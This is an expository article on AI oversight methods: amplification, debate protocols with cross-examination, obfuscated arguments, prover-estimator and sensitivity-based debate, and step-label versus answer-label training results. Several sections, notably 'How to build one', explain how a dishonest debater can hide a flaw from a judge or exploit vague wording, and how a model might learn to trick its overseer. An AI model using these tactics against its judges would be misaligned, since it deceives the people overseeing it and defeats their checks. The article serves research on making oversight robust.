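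The most important change, proposed by Irving and colleagues, is to train the Questioner against the Answerer, so that it learns to ask questions that help the Checker find inconsistencies. Suppose X gives 37 as the ledger's total, and 17 and 20 as the totals of its two halves. A Questioner that copies people asks for the two halves, and the Checker sees that they add up to 37. An adversarial Questioner could instead ask for the totals of the odd-numbered and even-numbered entries. If X correctly answers 10 and 26, the Checker can see that these add up to 36, which is inconsistent with the total X gave.

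Switching from imitation to adversarial training replaces amplification's process-based feedback on how to split a question with outcome-based feedback on whether the split exposed an error. Adversarial training therefore rewards a subquestion that exposes an error, even one that imitation would penalise.

An adversarial Questioner is especially useful for finding rare errors. A ledger with about a million entries has a tree of about two million questions. If X misreads one entry, every total above it will be consistent with the mistake. Training that picks questions at random has about a one in two million chance of picking that entry each time, while a Questioner that has located the mistake can reach it in 20 choices. But people no longer control the questions, and the Questioner also gains from asking ones that merely confuse the Checker.

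The change also removes the assumption, which ordinary amplification depends on, that a person or a model copying a person can question a lie more easily than a model can tell it. Debate and adversarial amplification need people only to recognise the lie once a model has exposed it. The opponent doesn't have to be the model that chooses the questions. In earlier versions of debate the opponent picked the subclaim to pursue, but in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* the prover, who has Alice's role, picks it.

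### Two rounds or ten levels

Debate can also be much shallower than ordinary amplification. Suppose there are 1,024 possible vacation destinations and the judge can reliably tell which of two is better. In the two-statement game from the table above, Alice names one destination, Bob names another, and the judge makes a single comparison. If Alice doesn't name the best destination, Bob can win by naming a better one, so she can guarantee that she won't lose only by naming the best.

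In amplification, a person who can only compare pairs would split the list in half, ask for the best destination in each half, and compare the two answers. Each half has to be split the same way, so the tree has $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ levels and 1,023 comparisons. The person could instead ask X which destination beats Alaska, but that question is about as hard as the original, and X would have to learn the answer from another tree.

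The debate is short because Bob finds the right comparison himself. An adversarial Questioner removes this advantage because it can ask "Is Bali better than Alaska?" straight away.

Two rounds are enough only when a single counterexample settles the question and the judge can recognise it. No single entry can refute a ledger total, so the ledger debate took three splits. Irving and colleagues note that even a simple statistic, such as the average of a large data set, needs a debate whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of entries.

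### Independent copies and saved copies

Christiano and colleagues consider the largest difference to be that a debater has a position to defend when answering subquestions, and an adversarial Questioner doesn't remove it. An independent copy of X asked to total entries 5–8 has no reason to say anything but 19, while Alice needs to say 23 to support her claim if she has claimed 40.

This matters most when the debate depends on chance. Each of 20 coin tosses could easily land heads, but all 20 will land heads only about once in a million tries. If Alice wants a simulation to end with 20 heads, she can defend each toss as plausible, and Bob can't point to a false step. An independent copy that simulates one toss has no reason to prefer heads. Irving and colleagues describe this problem for debates about random processes and leave it unsolved.

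Alice can also exploit vague wording. Suppose she supports her total of 40 by saying that the ledger up to entry 5 totals 21 and the rest totals 19. If Bob disputes the 21, she says she meant to include entry 5, and the first five entries do total 21. If he disputes the 19, she says she meant to exclude entry 5 from the first part, and entries 5–8 do total 19. Her total counts entry 5 twice, but each figure is correct on the reading she chooses.

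Barnes and Christiano's rules handle this with cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Alice as she was when she made the claim, and Bob can question it later. He asks whether the first part includes entry 5. The copy has no information about which figure he will dispute, so it can't choose its answer to protect that figure. If it says yes, he disputes the 19, because the remaining entries total 15. If it says no, he disputes the 21, because the first four total 17. If Alice later changes her story, Bob shows the judge the copy's answer.

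Bob could ask Alice what she meant, and in a debate this small that would be enough. A larger argument may contain far more vague terms than the judge has time to see clarified. Bob can then do most of the cross-examination out of the judge's sight and quote only the answers he needs.

Cross-examination restores only part of the independence that amplification has. The saved copy has no access to the rest of the debate, but it still has to defend a total of 40. If Bob asks it about entries 5–8, it has the same incentive as Alice to say 23, because its answers have to be consistent. In amplification, training gives a copy of X an incentive to answer correctly.

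In theory, even consistency adds a lot. If both debaters play perfectly, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The debaters have to commit to a solution too long for the judge to read in full, and the judge checks a small piece of it. But as Hubinger notes, no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the practical gain may be very small.

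### Hubinger's hybrid

A designer can also train on both signals at once. Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020) proposes debates in which each player is a person with access to the model, instead of the model alone. With $M$ for the model and $\text{Amp}(M)$ for the person and model together, training on one question works as follows:

1. $\text{Amp}(M)$ gives an argument, including what it thinks the answer is.
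2. The system records the argument and how $\text{Amp}(M)$ produced it, in enough detail for others to inspect the model's internal workings.
3. $\text{Amp}(M)$ decides whether the argument answers the question well enough. If not, the other player, also $\text{Amp}(M)$, takes a turn.
4. When the debate ends, $\text{Amp}(M)$ judges which player's arguments were more helpful.
5. Training updates $M$ using the verdict and the difference between its own answers and those of $\text{Amp}(M)$.

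If the designer simply adds these signals together with weights, the loss amounts to

$$L = \alpha \sum_{q} d\big(M(q), \text{Amp}(M)(q)\big) - \beta R + \gamma C$$

The sum runs over the questions put to $\text{Amp}(M)$ along the way, such as what to argue next, and $d$ measures how far apart two answers are. $R$ is the debate reward, positive for the winner and negative for the loser. $C$ is a penalty for catastrophic behaviour, which $\text{Amp}(M)$ estimates.

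In the ledger example, suppose $\text{Amp}(M)$ opens with the answer 36 and subtotals of 17 and 19 for the two halves. It judges this sufficient, the debate stops, and $M$ learns to give that answer directly. If it opens with 40 and subtotals of 17 and 23, it may detect that something is missing. The other player then gets a turn, and the verdict begins to matter. Hubinger considers this an advantage because training stays close to amplification while amplification works and becomes more like debate when it doesn't.

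The designer can also choose the mixture directly:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Shrink the weight on the verdict, $\beta$, to zero during training | Pure imitative amplification, with HCH as its limit |
| Shrink the weight on imitation, $\alpha$, to zero | Pure debate, though with people inside the players |
| Always stop after the first argument | Pure imitative amplification |
| Let the debates run longer | Closer to debate |
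| Maximise the debate reward but limit the distance from $\text{Amp}(M)$ | Debate that stays near HCH |

Hubinger mostly wants training to end at amplification, because it is easier to say what HCH would do than what a model trained to win debates would do. The debate reward is a temporary aid that gives the model more to learn from than imitation alone and encourages arguments the person wouldn't have thought of. In the later overview of 11 proposals, Hubinger adds that a model rewarded for how well a person performs with its help must learn to present what it knows clearly, but might also learn to trick the person.

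The proposal included no experiment, and readers soon found gaps in it. One reader pointed out that a weak model might never produce an argument that $\text{Amp}(M)$ accepts, so the debate might never end.

### People inside the players

A more serious objection in the comments concerns the people inside the players. The case for debate relies on what happens when both sides play to win, but the people in $\text{Amp}(M)$ aren't trained by the reward and may not play that way. The reader who raised this used rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose the model advises a person who dislikes paper and plays rock instead on a third of the occasions when the model recommends paper. The model should then adjust its advice:

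| Move | Model recommends | Person plays |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 17% | 33% |
| Paper | 50% | 33% |
| Scissors | 33% | 33% |

The pair plays perfectly, but the developer will eventually use the model alone. If the model then plays its own recommendations, an opponent who always chooses scissors will win half the games and lose only a sixth.

The reader suggested that if the developers trust the person enough to use either scheme, the person and model together should be more capable than the model alone, so the problem may not arise. Hubinger agreed, and added that the exact debate equilibrium matters less if training ends at amplification. He also said that in most cases $M$ should end up close to $\text{Amp}(M)$, so shifting the weight toward debate would recover the usual equilibrium.

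Rock-paper-scissors shows that Hubinger's reply works only if the person passes on good advice without distorting it. If all the weight is on the verdict, the loss doesn't train $M$ to match $\text{Amp}(M)$, and the model keeps its skewed advice. If all the weight is on imitation, $M$ learns to match $\text{Amp}(M)$, but each round of training turns a third of the remaining paper into rock. If the model starts with each move at 33%, paper falls to 22%, then 15%, and to less than 1% after ten rounds. The model ends up playing rock two-thirds of the time and scissors the rest, so an opponent who always plays rock never loses.

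## Long arguments with a hidden flaw

A debate saves the judge work only if one checked step is good evidence about all the unchecked steps. This was true in the ledger debate because Bob could add up the entries himself and always knew which half was wrong. If he knew that the total was wrong but not which half contained the error, Alice might win with a false answer, and the judge's one check would usually find no error.

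### Writing out every step

One way to let Bob find the flaw is to make Alice write everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves what a debate can achieve if she can do this.

They treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. A task is a set of instructions in which some steps are ordinary computation and others consult the oracle. One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws and run a particular statistical analysis on the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgment, so that step consults the oracle. The debaters can consult the oracle too, because they are assumed to be able to predict what a person would say. Only the judge's questions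 count as human work, because a real person has to answer them.

A debate protocol has to meet two requirements:

- **Completeness:** if the answer is yes, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least $c$, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the answer is no, an honest Bob keeps the probability that Alice convinces the judge to at most $s$, whatever she does.

Here $c$ is above one half and $s$ is below it. If people always give the same answer to the same question, $c = 1$ and $s = 0$. "Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself requires, and the judge needs much less. A dishonest debater can have unlimited computing power and still lose. The 2018 paper had to assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Here that claim is a theorem, but only for tasks that fit the model.

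The first protocol adapts the PSPACE debate about a computer's memory, and again each round halves the disputed part of the run. A run in the original debate could last $2^{50}$ steps, so only a debater with unlimited computing power would know what the memory contains at the halfway point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead consider runs that the debaters can carry out in full. If a run takes $T$ steps and uses $S$ units of memory, an honest debater's work grows like $T \log T$ and the judge's like $S \log T$, while the number of human judgments stays constant. A run of a million steps takes 20 rounds and a run of a billion takes 30, but in both cases a person judges only the one step left at the end.

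Cross-examination makes the protocol even simpler. Alice writes out the whole run, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks that step. For a legal contract, a person would see only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was. After training, the debate continues without people, and the developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocols can be interpreted as "a type of process-based feedback". The description fits when Bob is strong, because a single bad step is enough for Alice to lose even if her answer is right. If she gives the correct ledger total of 36 but the wrong subtotals of 16 and 20 for the halves, Bob points to the 16 and she loses. If Bob misses the error, her faulty reasoning earns the full reward, so the feedback is process-based only to the extent that Bob catches bad steps.

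People don't always agree, so in another protocol Alice predicts how likely a person is to say yes. Suppose she drops a study, claiming that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

This lets small errors add up. Alice could skew each of 1,000 predictions by a tenth of a percentage point without any single one looking wrong. The theorem therefore requires that if every human probability shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most $K\delta$. The number of human answers grows like $K^2$, so the saving disappears once $K$ reaches about $\sqrt{T}$.

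Even for $K = 1$, the constants in the published protocol require the judge to detect a difference of 1/600 between two probabilities, which takes roughly 20 million human answers about a single disputed step. The theorem shows that this number doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it doesn't show that collecting that many answers is practical.

The stricter condition is that the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post about the same model, explains why they might not be able to. A debater may reach an answer through shortcuts it learned in training, and the version that people can check may be much longer. Human thought is presumably also a kind of computation, so the gap shouldn't be exponential. But if writing the checkable version squares the number of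 steps, a solution of 100,000 steps grows to 10 billion.

Alice could instead write down only her shortcuts and unpack the one that Bob disputes. If she uses 1,000 shortcuts and each unpacks into 1,000 checkable steps, she writes 2,000 steps rather than a million. But Bob then has to know which shortcut is wrong before he sees it unpacked.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano had already run into this problem in 2020, in debates between people about physics. They screened their judges because the first ones they recruited online were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that the debate problems would be too hard for the judge to solve alone.

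The structured rules dealt with evasive and ambiguous debaters, but a debater with a wrong answer could still build a long argument that both sides knew was flawed, although neither could find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they were studying, including those about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early splits of the argument, nobody could tell which half contained the mistake without checking every claim.

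Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. Fast tests can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and finding the factors is so hard that encryption depends on it. Suppose the question is whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob says yes. He cites a test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. Alice says no and divides her claim in two at some number $X$:

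1. There is no such factor below $X$.
2. There is no such factor above $X$.

Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which. If Bob could reliably choose the false half at every split, he could find the factors. Alice picks $X$ so that both halves seem equally likely to hold.

Alice can also make the same complaint about Bob's proof, saying that some step is wrong though she can't tell which. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's has a flaw somewhere. If the judge checks one step of Bob's proof, it will be correct. A piece of Alice's argument will almost certainly be correct too, because after 20 splits she has about a million ranges, and at most two of them contain a factor.

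Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would convince a judge, because Bob could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. A failure to find a flaw is therefore good evidence for his proof but weak evidence for Alice's. The physics arguments had no similar feature that would alert a judge.

### How to build one

To build such an argument, a dishonest debater starts with a false answer. The debater then chooses a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. One of these is false, but each is about equally likely to be the false one, and the debater can defend both in the same way.

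Formal logic makes this exact. Let $F$ be the false answer and let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be unrelated statements that each have a 50% chance of being true. "$A \Rightarrow F$" means that $A$ implies $F$, and it counts as false only if $A$ is true and $F$ is false. The debater first claims $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$, then supports each with two more claims. Exactly one of the resulting four is false:

| If $A$ is | and | the false claim is |
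|---|---|---|
| False | $B$ is true | $B \Rightarrow A$ |
| False | $B$ is false | $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ |
| True | $C$ is true | $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| True | $C$ is false | $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |

After ten rounds of splitting each claim in two, there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false, so a judge who checks one at random will nearly always find it true.

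Arguments with a hidden flaw can be hard to distinguish from honest ones, since both can be long and can be ruined by a single error anywhere. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest argument trees for comparison. Each already contained about 30 claims with less than half of it filled in. At the ends of the branches, the two sides disagreed by at most a few percentage points, for example 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about physics, which is difficult for someone who had failed an easy physics question.

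Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would find a flaw. This requires the argument to be either short enough to search or robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind. For example, an expert may be right to feel 90% sure of an answer because they have seen hundreds of similar problems, but be unable to break that experience into steps a layperson could check.

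A reader suggested having both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, so that each could search the other's for mistakes. One of the researchers agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Doubly-efficient debate later formalized the idea in theorems with the same restriction.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. He multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He knows the factors, so he can catch her if she claims to know the answer and gets it wrong. But he needs test problems that she can't distinguish from the real ones, and for some puzzles based on cryptographic functions, it is hard to produce even one problem with a known solution. Alice could also say she doesn't know. Bob would then have to show that her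 ignorance about his number is evidence against her claims about RSA-2048, and the researchers had no formal way to do that.

### The same problem in amplification

Barnes and Christiano think obfuscated arguments may limit amplification too. A decomposition may include subquestions the model can't answer, and the combined answer may then be wrong. The overseer can't always distinguish such a decomposition from a sound one without working through all of it.

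Suppose H checks whether RSA-2048 has factors by asking X about two ranges, and X was trained on answers about still smaller ranges. "No factor here" is the right answer for nearly every small range, so X can learn to give that answer every time. H combines the two answers and concludes that the number is prime.

Training would eventually correct a misread entry in the ledger because it would reach that entry. Here there are far too many ranges for training to visit, and an adversarial Questioner wouldn't help because it can't find the factor either. Amplification does have one advantage over debate, where a dishonest debater has every reason to look for a split that hides a mistake. If H' only copies how people split questions, nothing rewards it for looking for such a split, so the problem would have to arise by accident.

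### Letting Bob be unsure

In the RSA debate, Bob's honest position is that one of Alice's claims is false, but he doesn't know which. The older rules give him no way to win by saying this, but *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes rules under which he can. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim. Alice, the prover, then has to pick a probability that he got wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

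Suppose Alice splits her claim into 100 subclaims, one for each range of possible factors, and one range contains a factor. Bob replies that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He therefore gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, though he is certain the main claim is false. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is, she'll probably pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is off by one percentage point. If she splits that range into 100 and bluffs again, his next estimate will be off by about a hundredth of a point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she earns almost nothing.

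This works only if Alice knows nothing about the flaw that Bob doesn't also know. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the protocol, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows more. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with similar knowledge and computing power, such as copies of the same model. The guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger than Bob.

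Bob can make the same reply to an honest argument. Suppose Alice presents a proof with 100 correct steps, and Bob says that one of them is wrong but he can't tell which. Each of his estimates is again off by only one point, so Alice can't gain much from any of them, even though she is right. To win reliably, she needs an argument that small errors can't overturn.

The paper calls this property $\rho$-stability. Suppose Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are each off by at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every such set of probabilities,

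$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

For the 100-step proof, $\rho$ is 100, since errors of 1% are enough to overturn it completely. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the subclaims and Alice has many to spare, $\rho$ can be close to 2.

Alice can win with a true answer only if she has a stable argument for it, but Bob can beat a false answer whether or not the argument is stable. A model trained this way might therefore fail to give many correct answers, but it shouldn't learn to give false ones. This is also a kind of process-based feedback, because the reward depends on the form of the argument as well as the truth of its conclusion.

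The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. With this definition, the main theorem failed. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and are now coauthors. The revised version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

The corrected theorem still has several limitations:

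- It covers the average over a set of questions. Alice can still get away with a false answer to some of them.
- Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he keeps up with her.
- The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him uses the true answers. Nobody can run it on a question that needs a debate, so training would have to find him some other way.
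- The bound on Bob's size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each split. For 10 subclaims this is about a billion. For 99 it has 90 digits.

The average reward an honest Alice can count on is also small. If $\rho$ is 4 and the argument is three levels deep, it is only $1/4^4$, or about 0.004, although the reward for the last round alone can be as high as 1.

### A first attempt at training

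Guan and Hou tested whether language models could learn to play, using multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Alice and Bob started from the same small open model, with 1 billion parameters in the main runs and 3 or 8 billion in others. They used GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash in place of the human judge.

Bob's probabilities didn't reliably improve, even though he was trained directly on the judge's labels for the subclaims. His accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward stayed negative or near zero, and her behavior hardly changed. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, her subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%, although he had access to the passage.

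Guan and Hou say these results don't refute prover-estimator debate, which seems right. They also argue that the failure is structural and not just a result of model size, but their evidence for this is weak. The largest model trained for only 120 steps, and experiments in which Alice can't break a claim into relevant parts can't test any theory about how she should do it. The debates were also too shallow for obfuscated arguments to be much of a threat, and Guan and Hou didn't construct any to test whether Bob could resist them.

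### Objecting to a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol, designed by Brown-Cohen and the three researchers who corrected the theorem. It replaces Bob's probabilities with a choice. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob then shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim.

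Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support a certain statistical assumption. According to her, 66 of them are sound and do support it. If most papers don't in fact support it, the true number is at most 49, so at least 17 of her 66 must be false. Bob doesn't need to know which. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a

$$\frac{17}{66} \approx \frac{1}{4}$$

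chance of picking a false one. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false one could overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he objects to the argument instead.

| What Alice claims about 99 papers | False subclaims needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check finds one |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and all do | 1 of 99 | 1 in 99 |
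| A majority must hold, and 50 do | 1 of 50 | 1 in 50 |
| A majority must hold, and 66 do | 17 of 66 | about 1 in 4 |
| A majority must hold, and all 99 do | 50 of 99 | about 1 in 2 |

The same idea works when some subclaims matter more than others. Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of at least zero. Every set of answers that would change the conclusion if they were all wrong must have a total weight of at least 1. He looks for the weights with the smallest sum:

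$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i$$

This minimum is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already studied in complexity theory, and it equals the $\rho$ in $\rho$-stability. Bob chooses subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false subclaims would change it, so their weights sum to at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. In the majority example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of $1/17$, so $\rho$ is $66/17$, or about 3.9.

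Each subclaim may itself need support. Whether a paper is sound could depend on 99 points about its methods, and each of those on 99 details. If Alice lies at the top and $\rho$ is at most 4 at every level, the random path stays on a false claim with probability at least 1/4 each time. After three levels it ends at a false detail with probability at least

$$\left(\frac14\right)^3 = \frac{1}{64}$$

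and a person who checks that detail catches her. The number of debates needed is therefore on the order of $4^3 = 64$, while checking every detail would take $99^3 = 970{,}299$ judgments. To catch a lie 95% of the time takes about 190 debates, which is still a tiny fraction of the full tree.

The new protocol also removes two weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee covers every individual question instead of an average, and honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. Bob follows the same procedure against every Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they haven't trained any models with the protocol.

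For training, a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie is still a weak signal, because a dishonest Alice may win 63 debates out of 64, while an honest Alice with a stable argument wins them all. A developer could run 190 debates about the same answer and reward Alice only if she won every one. This would combine many checks of individual steps into one strong verdict, but it would take 190 times the resources.

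### Why the saving has a limit

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose $\rho$ is at least some value at every split and the tree is $d$ levels deep. A checker who asks $m$ questions can then tell the true case from some false one with an advantage of at most

$$\frac{m}{\rho^{d}}$$

The advantage here is the difference between the chances of accepting the claim in the two cases. For any way of choosing the questions, some set of errors overturns the conclusion and will probably be missed by the checker, even if the checker can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, the checker needs at least 52 questions to be right 90% of the time, so the number of questions the protocol uses is of the right order.

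The result also shows why the new rules don't fix the RSA debate. An argument can be unsearchable because it is deep, as well as because it is fragile. Each of Alice's splits has only two parts, and both must hold, so $\rho$ is 2 and Bob has no grounds to object to any one split. But his chance of following the false claim halves with each split. After 20 splits it is about one in a million, and reaching single numbers would take about a thousand splits.

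Doubly-efficient debate is sometimes the better choice. For the tree with 970,299 details, a computer can easily handle the full text, so Alice could write out every detail, Bob could read them all, and a person would judge only the one Bob disputed. If the tree were ten levels deep, it would have about $9 \times 10^{19}$ details, and nobody could write it out. The new protocol would need on the order of $4^{10}$ debates, about a million, which is possible for models but far too many for a human to judge for every question.

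The lower bound assumes that the judge can use human judgment only by asking questions. Cryptographers have much stronger methods for checking a computation when they can read its code, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will read the code of human judgment. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about how people judge could help.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask whether stable arguments need a second debater. If a computation's result stays the same when a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers change, a single untrusted model can convince a judge who spot-checks on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ answers. The model must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the judge will check. Earlier work had shown that spot checks can't replace the second debater when the result depends on every answer being right.

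This fits Bob's role in the protocol of Li and colleagues. He needs to know how the argument fits together but not which subclaim is false, so a program that computed the weights and drew a random number could replace him. A strong opponent is most valuable where random checks are very unlikely to find the flaw, as in the ledger, where one wrong entry among a million changes the total. But the opponent helps there only if it can find that entry.

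### Stable arguments and fallible people

No one has shown that important questions usually have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists when enough independent pieces of evidence support the answer, because the majority still gives the right answer when some pieces are wrong. They also point out that this is a demanding condition, since the judge would need to know that the pieces are independent. If 40 of the 66 papers reuse the same faulty data set, one mistake overturns the majority, even though Alice's count makes the argument look robust.

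Several researchers consider stability a natural requirement. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a conclusion that depends on every human answer being right isn't worth much. Designers could add redundancy by asking several people or rephrasing a question. This is reasonable for a review of medical studies, but it helps less with a long mathematical proof, where every step has to hold, or a contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. For mathematics, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having a computer check the proofs and keeping debate for vaguer claims.

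In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She noted that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had started from, since it rules out arguments in which errors accumulate. She thought the debaters in 2020 might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she gave an example where a stable argument seems hard to find, that of a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. The model may translate a sentence correctly but be unable to give evidence that a person could check.

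This is partly an empirical question, and little evidence exists. Irving said that experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, also commenting on the post, proposed testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct. The honest debater would then have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it isn't clear what independent evidence of naturalness would look like.

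The theorems also assume that people, even when they err, answer like Li and colleagues' oracle, which gives each question one fixed answer that counts as the truth. Suppose instead that people wrongly reject 1% of true details, independently each time. An honest Alice who had to win all 190 debates would fail about 85% of the time. The developer could allow her a few losses, but would then need many more debates to distinguish her from a liar who loses only slightly more often.

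Shared errors are worse. If people consistently overlook a certain statistical flaw, and 17 of the 66 papers have it, Alice will win every time Bob sends one of them to human judges. The protocol is designed to reproduce what people would conclude if they checked everything, and in this case they would reach the wrong conclusion. When a reader asked Irving about systematic bias, he agreed that it could make the full human evaluation unsafe even without debate. His example was that many organisations plan to use such methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research, where the human judges will want to believe that a new safety scheme works.

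## Step labels against answer labels in training

Designers of debate and amplification schemes have to decide how much training should reward answers and how much reasoning. The most direct evidence comes from simpler experiments in which a single model solves mathematics problems and researchers change only the labels. The problems have an answer key, so researchers can check whether each kind of label led to right answers, sound reasoning or both.

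### Two studies of mathematics problems

Uesato and colleagues trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In the most process-based version, the model imitated full solutions written by people. In the most outcome-based version, it saw five worked examples, wrote its own solutions and learned from those that ended in the right number. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. The last column covers only solutions with a correct final answer.

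| Training | How the system picked a solution | Wrong final answers | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating full solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating full solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitating full solutions | Reward model trained on answer labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Right answers only | Reward model trained on answer labels | 16.6% | 12.4% |

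The two kinds of training led to nearly the same share of wrong answers. Answer labels took one to four tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, while full solutions took hundreds. But the model trained only on right answers made many more trace errors. The trace error figures are noisy, since people checked 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The answer-trained model's 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

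Surprisingly, the reward model in the fourth row, trained only on answer labels, was almost as good at avoiding trace errors as one trained on step labels. Its scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. When they used an answer-trained reward model to supply the reward, instead of checking answers directly, trace errors in the outcome-based version fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

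*TIPS*, a later method from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses the same effect deliberately. It trains a model to think about a solution and then predict whether the solution's answer is correct. The reward depends only on that prediction, but the model also gets better at judging individual steps, because checking them helps it predict correctly. A debate judge trained on verdicts about final answers might likewise learn to check the reasoning, at least in subjects where bad reasoning usually leads to bad answers.

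OpenAI researchers repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) and got a clearer result. They used GPT-4-based models and the MATH dataset, a harder set of competition problems. People marked the steps of each solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake for most of the data. The resulting training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, compared with 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions in the study by Uesato and colleagues.

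Lightman and colleagues didn't use these labels to train the model that wrote the solutions. They tested how well reward models could pick a correct solution out of many. The reward model trained on step labels picked one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, well ahead of the one trained on answer labels, and its lead grew as there were more solutions to choose from. The same happened on recent exams that the models couldn't have seen, with 100 solutions per problem:

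| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | Trained on answer labels | Trained on step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

On the three AP exams, the answer-trained reward model did worse than a simple vote.

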